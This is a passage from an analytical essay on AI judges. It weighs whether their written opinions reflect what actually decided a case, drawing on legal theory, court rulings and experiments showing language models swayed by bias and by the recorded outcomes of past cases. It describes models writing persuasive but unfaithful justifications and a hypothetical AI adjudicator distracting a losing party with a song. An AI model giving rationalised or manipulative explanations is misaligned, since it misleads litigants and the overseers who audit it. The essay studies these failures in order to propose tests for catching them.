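Volokh is right that a program doesn't want to be reelected, but the landlord's complaint doesn't depend on anyone's motives. If the tenant's job tipped the ruling, the landlord lost for a reason the law doesn't allow, whether or not anybody meant to conceal it. Volokh also points out, when discussing hacking, that one program might decide every case in a jurisdiction. A judge who favors teachers affects only the landlords who come before her, while a program with the same bias could affect every landlord whose case is heard there.

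Rerunning cases is the strongest part of Volokh's proposal. Arcuschin and colleagues showed that it works, though detecting a small bias may take thousands of files. Volokh accepts that subtle biases could go undetected, and he worries that particular words in a brief might sharply change a ruling.

The weak point of the test is that he lets a persuasive explanation excuse a difference it finds. For example, DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor a longer sentence for embezzlement than it gave a receptionist. If asked why, it could generate the explanation that a doctor betrays a greater trust. That might well persuade the examiners to leave the model unchanged, even if it had simply associated doctors with longer sentences.

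The examiners would do better to treat the explanation as a guess and test it. They could give the doctor and the receptionist equal access to the money and equal responsibility for it, then see whether the gap closes. They would still do reruns, but would no longer judge whether the explanation is right by how persuasive it is.

### Discovery and justification

The work of the legal realists, American lawyers and scholars of the early twentieth century, supports Volokh's position. They doubted that written opinions show how judges decide. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in *The Judgment Intuitive* (1929) that he studied a case, brooded over it and waited for a hunch before writing the opinion. Jerome Frank argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges generally work backward from a tentative conclusion to the premises that would support it.

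Richard Wasserstrom, a philosopher of law, replied in *The Judicial Decision* (1961) that this treats two questions as one: how a judge arrives at a conclusion, which he called discovery, and whether she can defend it, which he called justification. A chemist may dream of a molecule's structure, but nobody rejects the structure for that reason once experiments have confirmed it. Likewise, if the statute supports the tenant, it shouldn't matter that the judge began with a hunch.

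This is a good answer to the objection that a ruling is bad because it started as an intuition, but it doesn't fully support Volokh's conclusion. The chemist's dream is harmless because she would have given up the idea if the experiment had failed. Similarly, a judge who would have dropped her hunch on finding that the notice was on time has based her ruling on the statute, wherever the hunch came from. But if a model can write an acceptable opinion for either party and never changes its ruling while doing so, writing the justification hasn't ruled anything out.

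The distinction also gives less protection when the law leaves room for more than one result. Let $J$ be the set of rulings that a competent opinion could support. If

$$J=\{\text{tenant}\}$$

then the law settles the case, and the landlord has little reason to care what went on inside the judge. But suppose that the statute doesn't define "moving out", so that a competent judge could count the thirty days either from the move or from the return of the keys. Then

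$$J=\{\text{tenant},\ \text{landlord}\}$$

and something other than the availability of a justification has to select the winner. It could be a view about what the deadline is for, which would be a legitimate ground, or it could be the funeral. Volokh's machine would choose the more persuasive of the two opinions, but that only moves the question to what makes one of them more persuasive.

### The case for judicial candor

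David Shapiro's *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987) argues that every other restraint on judges depends on candor. Constitutions, statutes and precedents can't do much to restrain a judge who feels free to believe one thing about them and write another. Written reasons also let other people criticize a judge's reasoning, but this helps only if the judge really relied on those reasons.

Suppose a judge privately thinks the thirty days began when the tenant returned the keys, but she feels sorry for the tenant and so writes that they began with the move. She has not let the statute, as she understands it, constrain her ruling. The landlord's lawyer will spend the appeal arguing about the meaning of "moving out", even though the judge already agrees with him on that point.

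In *Judicial Sincerity* (2008), Micah Schwartzman distinguishes sincerity, or saying what one believes, from candor, or disclosing what is relevant. He argues that judges have a duty of sincerity because legitimacy requires it. Courts force people to pay money or go to prison, so they owe those people a justification that the judges themselves accept.

A sincere opinion can still be unfaithful. If Katz is right that the federal judges didn't notice their own bias, they believed what they wrote. Their opinions still left out something that affected the rulings. Defenders of candor can hardly ask a person to report influences she doesn't know about, so the duty they describe is less demanding than faithfulness.

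It isn't clear that a language model believes anything, so the part of the argument about deceit is hard to apply. The part about restraint is still easy to apply, because a thirty-day limit restrains an AI judge only if changing the limit can change its ruling, and researchers can check this without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

Volokh's best reply is that the restraint can come from outside the program. Evaluators can reject a program before a court adopts it, auditors can rerun its cases, and an appeal court can correct its mistakes about the law. This is convincing when a legal question has one right answer, but less so for discretionary decisions, where the appeal court usually defers to the first judge.

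### Explanations that need not describe the program

Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman warned in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) that an AI judge's written justification might not explain what the algorithm does. Volokh quotes the warning and agrees with it, but he disagrees with them about whether such a gap matters.

*Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* (Re 2024) distinguishes two ways that effective rhetoric can make an opinion less accurate. The opinion can misreport what brought about the result, and it can hide that the result isn't justified. Re repeats an example from the joint paper. An AI adjudicator searches the losing party's social media, learns that he likes the Rolling Stones, tells him that "you can't always get what you want" and plays the song. This may comfort him, but it distracts him from asking whether he should have lost.

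Volokh could answer that a panel of retired judges wouldn't be fooled by this. That is probably true in the Rolling Stones example, but the panel only certifies the program. Afterward, the program writes for people like the landlord, who are easier to distract, and whoever runs it may be pleased if those people accept their losses without complaint.

### The Martian and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge cannot have the right kind of reasons, even if it never makes a mistake. Testing might show which AI judges give their real reasons, but on this view that wouldn't help.

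He imagines two judges, a Martian and a syntax monster. The Martian lives in a universe governed entirely by physical laws, and calculates from the positions of particles what ink a human judge would have put on the page. The syntax monster calculates the same thing from patterns in existing texts. Both produce the same opinion, word for word, as the human judge would have written.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi requires only that a decision rest on something normative, such as a rule, a precedent or a legal value. Suppose a ruling orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. "Because there is a rule that says so" would be an attempt to show that he ought to pay, even if the rule were a bad one. An honest Martian would talk about particles, and an honest syntax monster would talk about the arrangement of characters in other documents. Neither would be trying to show that Tom ought to pay.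 Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI built on current data-driven methods will always decide by correlation, so its decisions will never meet this standard.

He answers Volokh that it isn't enough for an opinion to give good reasons. An onlooker could also think of good reasons for the Martian's ruling, but the Martian would not have based its ruling on them. The basis matters because in many cases several results are defensible, or nobody knows which one is right. In those cases, a result is right partly because it came from a process people can defend in advance, and a process that decides by reasons is easier to defend than one that decides by correlations.

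He also considers letting AI rulings stand only if they turn out to be justified. Someone like a human judge would have to check each one from scratch, which would make the AI redundant.

If he is correct, there is little point in testing whether an AI judge's legal reasons are faithful, because an honest account of its decision would contain no legal reasons.

The best reply is that how a model learns doesn't settle how it decides a case. A model trained to predict text may do so partly by applying rules, because the people who wrote the text applied them. The experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant" inside a model showed that the model was using an intermediate idea. If a similar experiment on an AI judge found an internal representation of "the notice was late", and removing it reversed the ruling, it would be reasonable to say that the tenant won because the notice was late.

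Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes a similar argument on behalf of human judges. He considers the objection that neurons, rather than legal reasons, produce their decisions, and replies that this is the wrong level of description because the reasoning happens in conscious thought. A defender of AI judges can say that describing an AI's rulings in terms of correlations is the wrong level too. Ebrahimi Afrouzi rejects the comparison because he thinks an algorithm is reducible to the electricity in its circuits, while human reasoning isn't reducible to brain activity. He says there is a widespread consensus about human reasoning, but philosophers still argue about it, and it is less obvious that programs and minds differ in this way.

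This reply shows only that a model could decide on a legal ground. Experiments are needed to establish whether a particular model does so, and the results so far are mixed. In the tests that swapped one article of the human-rights convention for another, models tended to keep the same answer.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that juries are a problem for his argument, because they give no reasons and the jurors may not agree on any. He suggests that juries decide facts rather than law, or that each juror has a reason for their vote, but he isn't sure that either answer works. However, a jury's bare verdict doesn't mislead anyone about its grounds, whereas an AI judge's opinion can, and this difference helps his argument.

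### Whether the decider has to be the author

A related objection is that deciding and justifying are one activity. A judge may not make a ruling she can't justify in law, so the duty to give reasons limits how she can rule. She also has to decide by the standards she will later cite. On this view, a text that merely resembles an opinion isn't one, because nobody went through the process it describes. The objection is strongest for discretionary decisions, because the law gives the choice to the judge who hears the case, and a statistical summary of other judges' past choices is not that judge's choice.

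Many human opinions would fail the same standard. Re thinks people expect the deciding court itself to justify its ruling, and aren't satisfied if somebody else could do so. He notes that law clerks reportedly draft most American judicial opinions. He calls such texts "ratified rationalizations", meaning justifications that someone else wrote and the judge then officially endorsed.

A strict rule of authorship would rule out this common practice. Some machines might come closer to the ideal than a busy judge does, because an AI judge that decided only from its own fixed notes would at least have used the material in its opinion.

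Re separates the result of a case, the legal rule it lays down and the opinion. A judge can handle each one alone, take guidance from a machine or delegate it entirely to the machine. In Shenzhen, the judge delegates much of the opinion but not the result, while the AAA's arbitrator takes guidance on both. Re expects judges to use machines first for help with opinions. Courts might also use them to add explanations to the many rulings that now come with none, such as one-line denials of appeals. Those explanations could have nothing to do with why the court ruled as it did, and parties who knew that might prefer the one-line denial.

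Re also predicts that persuasive opinions could lose their value once anyone can produce them. Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{persuasive})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{persuasive})}=\frac{\Pr(\text{persuasive}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{persuasive}\mid\text{wrong})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})}$$

In a hypothetical example, half of all rulings in hard cases are right, and human authors write a persuasive opinion for 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones. A reader who finds an opinion persuasive can then be 67% confident that the ruling is right. If a machine writes a persuasive opinion for 98% of the right rulings and 93% of the wrong ones, her confidence should be only 51%, barely above the 50% she would have had without reading it. Re thinks readers may stop reading opinions and judge rulings by who made them and what their consequences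 will be.

Volokh's AI judge compares the best opinion for the tenant with the best opinion for the landlord, and the gap between them could be informative even when both are very good. However, the parties would see only the winning opinion. Re suggests requiring an independently validated AI tool to write a dissent in every case. The landlord could then compare the best argument for his side with the winning opinion, but he still wouldn't know which considerations had produced the ruling.

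Re presents these predictions as speculative. He also describes a better outcome, in which excellent arguments on both sides make it obvious who should win.

### When the law requires the actual grounds

In the United States, the rule that comes closest to requiring real reasons applies to government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from benefiting fully from shares they bought during the company's reorganization. The Commission relied on what it took to be the courts' existing rules for people in positions of trust, but the Supreme Court held that those rules did not support the order. The Commission's lawyers also defended the order on the basis of the agency's expertise, but the Court refused to uphold it on a ground the Commission had not used when issuing it.

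Under the same judgment, an appeal court must affirm a lower court's correct result even if the lower court gave a wrong reason, because sending the case back for the same result on a better ground would be wasteful. But it can't affirm an agency's result on a new ground that requires a decision Congress left to the agency.

*Chenery* stops lawyers from inventing reasons later, but it doesn't require anyone to check that the original reasons were the real ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission later reached the same result with a new explanation, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1947.

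In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court examined whether an official's stated reason was his real one. The Secretary of Commerce wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The record showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Court accepted that the evidence before him could support such a decision, but sent the matter back because the stated reason seemed "contrived".

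In the terms used earlier, the explanation was plausible but not faithful, and the Court rejected it for that reason. The Court was more lenient about omissions, since an agency may have unstated reasons as well as its stated one, but the problem here was closer to idle citation. Such cases are rare because judges normally won't investigate an official's thinking without strong evidence of bad faith.

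In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on what European data-protection law entitles a person to know about an automated decision (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

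That is a request for a counterfactual explanation. A company shouldn't get one by asking a language model, because Mayne and colleagues found that models are poor at identifying the smallest change that would reverse their own answers. The company would need to change the data and run the system again.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, the provision most clearly relevant to courts, gives people a right to an explanation when someone uses a high-risk AI system to make a decision that seriously affects them. High-risk systems include those that help judicial authorities interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and those used similarly in arbitration. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't expressly require the reasons that actually determined the decision, so a court might try to comply by stating that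 a model wrote the first draft and pointing to the opinion.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses until December 2, 2027. Because the Article 86 right exists only where a system counts as high-risk, a litigant probably could not rely on it before then.

| Legal source | Whom it binds | Does it reach an AI judge in a court? |
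|---|---|---|
| *Chenery* | US federal agencies, including immigration judges, who belong to the Justice Department | No. Appeal courts may affirm on other grounds. |
| *Department of Commerce* | US federal agencies | No. The statute behind it excludes courts. |
| C-203/22 | Companies and public bodies that make automated decisions about people in the EU | Possibly, but countries can restrict the right to protect court proceedings, and it generally doesn't apply if a human really decides. |
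| Article 86 | Those who use listed high-risk AI systems in the EU | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply. |

The Supreme Court's reason for exempting courts in *Chenery* doesn't fit every ruling by an AI judge. If the statute let the AI judge award a "fair" share of the deposit for a worn floor, the appeal court would normally leave that choice to the AI judge, as the Supreme Court left such a choice to the Commission. The appeal court would then have the same reason to insist on the ground that the AI judge actually used.

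## Whether an opinion can bind later rulings

An opinion can also affect people who took no part in the case. In a system of precedent, such as that of England or the United States, a later court may have to apply the AI judge's rule that the thirty days begin when the tenant moves out, even if the father's funeral, rather than that rule, decided the first case.

### How a precedent binds

Only an opinion's holding, also called the ratio decidendi, binds later courts, and the rest is dicta. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning*, a judgment typically recites the facts, identifies the disputed question of law, reasons about it, answers it and announces who wins. The holding is the answer, together with the facts it depends on. Most cases set no precedent, because the parties disagree only about what happened.

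Judges rarely mark out the holding, and even when they do, their exact wording doesn't bind anyone. A later court has to construct the holding from the whole text, and it may be unclear how general the holding is. In a well-known case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposing snail in it, and the manufacturer had to compensate her. The holding could cover only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can cause injury. The holding in the deposit case could cover only deposits, or every legal deadline that starts when someone moves out. The reasoning in the opinion usually helps settle how far the holding extends.

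The later court must then either follow the precedent or distinguish it, which means pointing to a difference between the cases that justifies a different result. The encyclopedia gives two formal limits on distinguishing. Suppose the first holding is that the facts $H$ are enough for the tenant to win. A later court can rule for the landlord by adding a further fact $g$:

$$H\rightarrow\text{tenant}\qquad\text{but}\qquad H\cup\{g\}\rightarrow\text{landlord}$$

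The new holding must keep every fact in $H$ and still decide the first case for the tenant, so $g$ can't be a fact of the first case. If the next landlord sent his notice late because his tenant gave him a false address, the court could distinguish the first case on that ground. But if both landlords sent their notices by post, the court could not rule for the second landlord on that ground.

These rules concern only the text. Traditionally, the holding is whatever was necessary to support the result, where "necessary" means necessary to the opinion's argument, not to the process inside the judge. Even if the funeral decided the case and the deadline had no effect on the ruling, the deadline is still the holding, because no other reason in the opinion supports a ruling for the tenant.

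### Reasons as commitments

Frederick Schauer, an American legal philosopher, argued in his 1995 article *Giving Reasons*, and again in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), that a judge who gives a reason for a ruling also takes a position on other cases. This is because a reason is almost always more general than the result it supports. For example, someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast.

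Schauer thinks giving a reason creates a commitment. If a man tells a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children, the friend may well ask him to support another charity that does the same. The commitment is only presumptive, so he can refuse because he is out of money, but he now needs an excuse. Schauer compares reason-giving to promising, because both lead people to rely on what someone has said.

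He also describes a commitment a court didn't keep. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court stopped courts from enforcing agreements that kept people of certain races from buying homes. Its reason was that private discrimination becomes the government's action when courts enforce it. That reason would also have covered racist wills and the use of trespass law against sit-in protesters, but the Court was unwilling to apply it in those cases. Schauer says such a pattern suggests the court never took its reason very seriously.

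### Whether the reason has to be operative

Schauer's own account suggests that a reason can commit a court even if it didn't determine the first ruling. He accepts that many opinions, perhaps most, support results that judges reached on other grounds, but he still thinks the reasons in them commit the court. Promises work the same way. If a man promises to lend his neighbor a ladder only because he wants to impress her, he still has to lend it.

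The next tenant, whose landlord sent his notice on the fortieth day, paid her filing fee because of the published reason. If the court applies that reason, she gets what she relied on, and what determined the first judge's ruling makes no difference to her. The duty of sincerity that Schwartzman defends matters more to the landlord who lost the first case.

In human courts, an opinion can bind later judges even if it doesn't give the reasons that determined the ruling. The judges who sign a majority opinion may each have had a different private reason for their decision, but judges appointed decades later still have to follow the opinion. *Insincere Rules*, an essay on lawmaking, argues that judges even have an incentive to announce rules they don't quite mean, because higher courts can't review every decision below them. For instance, a court that would accept a forty-day deadline for landlords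 might announce a thirty-day one because it expects some of them to be late. Lower courts would still have to apply the thirty-day deadline.

The opposing argument is that a promise is useful only if it affects what the promisor does later. A human judge who has published the deadline rule will probably remember it, and lawyers will quote it to her if she doesn't. An AI judge that starts every case from a blank conversation has no memory of its earlier opinions. Unless someone adds the old opinion to the new file or trains the model on it, the opinion won't affect the next ruling. The model will decide that case on whatever basis it decided the first, so the opinion is only a forecast, and an unreliable one if the funeral decided the first case.

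A reason that did not determine the ruling may also make a worse rule. Suppose the AI judge favors the tenant because of the funeral, then looks for the strongest-sounding ground and settles on the principle that a tenant moves out when she stops sleeping in the flat. The tenant wins under that principle, but it also covers students who go home in June and keep their keys until September, and nothing in the first case required the judge to consider them. Human judges have a similar problem. Sherwin, writing in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, notes that modern judges openly make law for future cases as they explain their decisions. She also discusses Schauer's concern that having a concrete dispute in front of them biases the rules they make.

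The objection is stronger if precedents aren't rules. *Do precedents create rules?* (Lamond, 2005) argues that a precedent is a decision about the balance of reasons in one case, which later courts must treat as correct. If the funeral determined the ruling, the opinion describes a weighing of reasons that never took place, and later courts would have to treat it as correct.

The next tenant has a fair claim to the deadline rule because it is in the published opinion, even if the deadline didn't decide the first case. But she can expect an AI judge to honor that claim only if the deadline did decide the first case, or if something else makes the judge apply the published text.

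### Who has to follow the opinion

A human judge can follow an AI judge's opinion much as she follows one by a judge who died in 1890. If the law requires her to treat the opinion as precedent, she needs only its text to apply it.

Faithfulness matters more if the opinion doesn't strictly bind the human judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates practical authority, where a decision is law because a court made it, from theoretical authority, where the circumstances of the decision, such as who decided the case and what arguments they heard, are a good reason to think it correct. If the funeral determined the ruling, the ruling is no evidence that a careful reading of the statute favors the tenant. She should then give the opinion only as much weight as its arguments deserve.

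Nobody can tell from an AI judge's opinion whether the judge will follow it; that takes observing how the judge rules in later cases. GPT-5.2's argument against swerving the runaway car would have made a good holding, but the model swerved when the genders changed.

### Past decisions on refund requests

*Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how past decisions affect a model's next one. The test used 65 requests under paraphrased versions of nine public policies, including Steam's refund rules and Apple's warranty. All 65 were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which, in four tries, approved each request at least once and denied it at least once.

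The model then decided each request alongside three past cases, which were near-copies of the request with a few details changed. In one set, the changed facts called for approval under the policy, and in the other they called for denial. The researchers showed each set with every case marked APPROVE, with every case marked DENY, and with no decisions at all. The request and the policy stayed the same throughout. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the request:

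| Decision recorded on the past cases | Past facts favor approval | Past facts favor denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the recorded decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by 41.7 percentage points, averaged over the two sets of facts:

$$\frac{(44.1-5.6)+(73.6-28.7)}{2}=41.7$$

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. Without recorded decisions, the approval rate was 26.2 points lower after past cases that deserved approval than after past cases that deserved denial. Even after three correctly approved cases, DeepSeek approved 44.1% of the time, compared with 55.1% with no past cases.

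One customer requested a refund for a game he had played for three hours, because an update had removed the cooperative mode. DeepSeek approved the request in none of six tries when the three past cases it was shown were marked DENY, and in all six when they were marked APPROVE. One of those cases concerned in-game currency, which is not refundable under the policy. A court with such an approval among its precedents would want to know why the earlier judge had allowed it. The model was given only the word APPROVE, without reasons, and in one of its answers it cited "similar past cases" as support.

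Copying the outcome of a similar case is different from applying a holding, which identifies the facts that matter. Schauer points out in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* that the maxim "treat like cases alike" is nearly empty without a standard for what counts as alike. Suppose another schoolteacher sues for her deposit over a scratched floor, but her landlord sent his notice on time, on the twentieth day. Copying the earlier outcome would give her the money, but the holding would not help her. The holding would help a photographer who rents a studio under the same statute and whose landlord was late, even though his case looks quite different.

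The past decisions had much less influence when they came from near-copies of a different request under the same policy. In a run that compared the two sets of cases directly, the effect fell from 42.7 points to 9.0, with a confidence interval that reached zero. The drop is consistent with the model mostly copying the outcomes of similar-looking cases, but the two sets also involved different rules.

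The effect of the facts is harder to interpret. A customer who played for three hours may look like a worse candidate for a refund next to three customers who had played for less than two hours. Noticing this difference resembles distinguishing a precedent, but the effect could also come from contrast, in which strong cases make any other case look weak. Human annotators judged 40 of the requests, and the effect was about as large on those they would approve as on those they would deny, so it wasn't only a correction toward the right answer.

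The experiment used refund and claims decisions based on short fact sheets, not court cases. The past cases came without opinions, so the experiment shows how models respond to outcomes alone. A stated holding might guide them better.

### Replacing the model

A court may replace its AI judge when the developer releases a better model or withdraws the old one. The old opinions remain unchanged, but a different system now decides the cases. Human courts usually replace a few members at a time, whereas a court that switches models could replace all its judges at once.

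Yao and colleagues have some indirect evidence of how much this could matter. They took 34 requests, made under invented policies, that were close calls for DeepSeek, and had GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 decide each one twice. Each model made the same decision both times on 32 of the 34. Two tries are a weak test of any single request, but a model with even odds on every request would have repeated its decision on only about half of them. A tenant with an even chance before one model might therefore be almost certain to win or lose before the next.

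Evidence that the old model's opinions were faithful also doesn't show that the new model's will be. The deadline may have decided the old model's cases but have little effect on the new model's. However, recorded decisions also shifted Luna's and Haiku's rulings, by about 31 points each on the invented policies. A court that wants its case law to keep influencing rulings after a change of model therefore has reason to include that case law in the new model's input.

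### Supplying the opinion with each new case

The simplest way to make an opinion bind later rulings is to add it to each new case file. The holding then becomes part of the input, so it can affect the new ruling whether or not it determined the first one. But the model may copy the earlier result and ignore the holding.

A court could test whether a model applies an earlier holding by giving it one of two invented opinions. In both, the landlord's notice came 50 days after the move and 40 days after the tenant returned the keys, and the tenant wins. One opinion holds that the landlord's thirty days began with the move, and the other that they began with the return of the keys. In the new case, the notice comes 35 days after the move and 25 days after the return of the keys, so the tenant should win under the first holding and lose on the deadline under the second. If the model rules for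 her equally often with either opinion in the file, it isn't applying the holding.

The court also has to choose which opinions to supply. A search for similar wording will tend to find lookalikes, which had the most influence in the refund experiment, and it could miss the photographer's studio case.

Mistakes in the stored decisions can also spread to later ones. When Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the stored decisions at random, DeepSeek's decisions moved 15.7 points toward the errors. Having a model decide each stored case again before showing it reduced this shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, less than the 70% they had aimed for. A court that follows precedent couldn't adopt this remedy, because a precedent generally binds even a later court that thinks it wrong.

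Lawyers will also argue about what the opinion means. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) observe that a judge should be open to persuasion but shouldn't simply side with the better advocate. They designed an experiment in which models decide hard appeals after reading arguments by stronger and weaker advocates. Adding a binding opinion to the case materials would show whether the model still follows the holding when the better advocate argues against it.

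### Turning the holding into a program

A court could instead write the holding as a rule that ordinary software applies. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) developed the general approach in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A language model translates a question into a program, and conventional software runs the program to get the answer. For the deposit case, the rule would be

$$\text{late}\iff \text{date of notice}-\text{date of move}>30\text{ days}$$

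The tenant's job and the funeral don't appear in this rule, so they can't affect how the software applies it. Changing thirty to sixty would change the ruling in every case that depends on the difference. The rule would stay the same if the court replaced the model.

When software applies the rule, discretion shifts to the choice of inputs. If the tenant left on Monday but her sofa stayed until Friday, someone has to decide which day to enter as her move-out date. A model influenced by the funeral could enter Monday, and the software would then correctly calculate that the notice was late. The person who writes the rule also has to decide how general to make it, a question that courts often leave open for years. Calculation also can't determine whether scratches are "ordinary wear".

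The program also needs a way to distinguish cases. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, formalize part of this. They represent a case as a set of factors, each of which favors one side. If $F_1$ is the set of factors in the new case, $F_2$ the set in the precedent, $o_2$ the precedent's winner and $s(f)$ the side that factor $f$ favors, then $f$ is a distinction if

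$$\big(f\in F_2\setminus F_1\ \text{and}\ s(f)=o_2\big)\quad\text{or}\quad\big(f\in F_1\setminus F_2\ \text{and}\ s(f)\neq o_2\big)$$

A distinction is either an advantage that the earlier winner had and that is missing in the new case, or one that the earlier loser's side has now but lacked before. The false address is a distinction of the second kind. Further rules determine whether a distinction is significant, based on whether other factors in the new case can make up for it.

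The researchers gave six language models 253 pairs of cases with four factors each. The models were good at listing the distinctions, but they found the exact set of significant ones in only 11% to 34% of the pairs. The scoring was strict, since one missed distinction made the whole answer wrong, and newer models may do better. A conventional program got every answer right because the researchers had defined the right answers by the rules it followed. So conventional software is the safer choice for this step once a case is a list of factors. The study's cases were lists from the start, but a court would first have to extract the factors from briefs and emails.

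### Checking new rulings against earlier holdings

A court could also let the AI judge rule freely, then have a person or another program compare each ruling with the earlier holdings. The court would send back any ruling that neither followed a relevant holding nor distinguished it. This check would catch open contradictions regardless of which model wrote the opinion or whether it had seen the precedent.

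It would be less effective against a fluent writer. No two cases are identical, so the AI judge could rule against the next tenant on the ground that her landlord sent his notice by courier. If the first landlord used the post, that satisfies both formal limits on distinguishing. The checker would have to recognize that the courier is legally irrelevant, and Zhang and colleagues' models did worst at the step of judging which differences matter.

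The court could test this by removing the courier from the file and rerunning the case many times. If the landlord still usually wins, the courier didn't explain the departure from precedent. If the tenant now usually wins, the courier did make a difference, and an appeal court can decide whether it should have.

The checker also needs to know what counts as a holding. Schauer suspects that judges often call a statement a holding if they want to follow it and dictum if they don't. A clearer definition may reduce this. *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent* (2023) reports that after the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit changed its definition of a holding, the court was more likely to follow its precedents in disputes over whether an earlier statement was a holding. According to the article, the new definition also gives judges an incentive to overreach.

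An AI judge could overreach with almost no effort. In a dispute over a deposit, it could write twenty pages and answer a dozen questions that neither side had raised and that did not affect the ruling. A court could guard against this by treating a ground as a holding only if changing it, alone or together with the other stated grounds, changes the ruling on a rerun. The court would have to run that test while it still had the model that decided the case.
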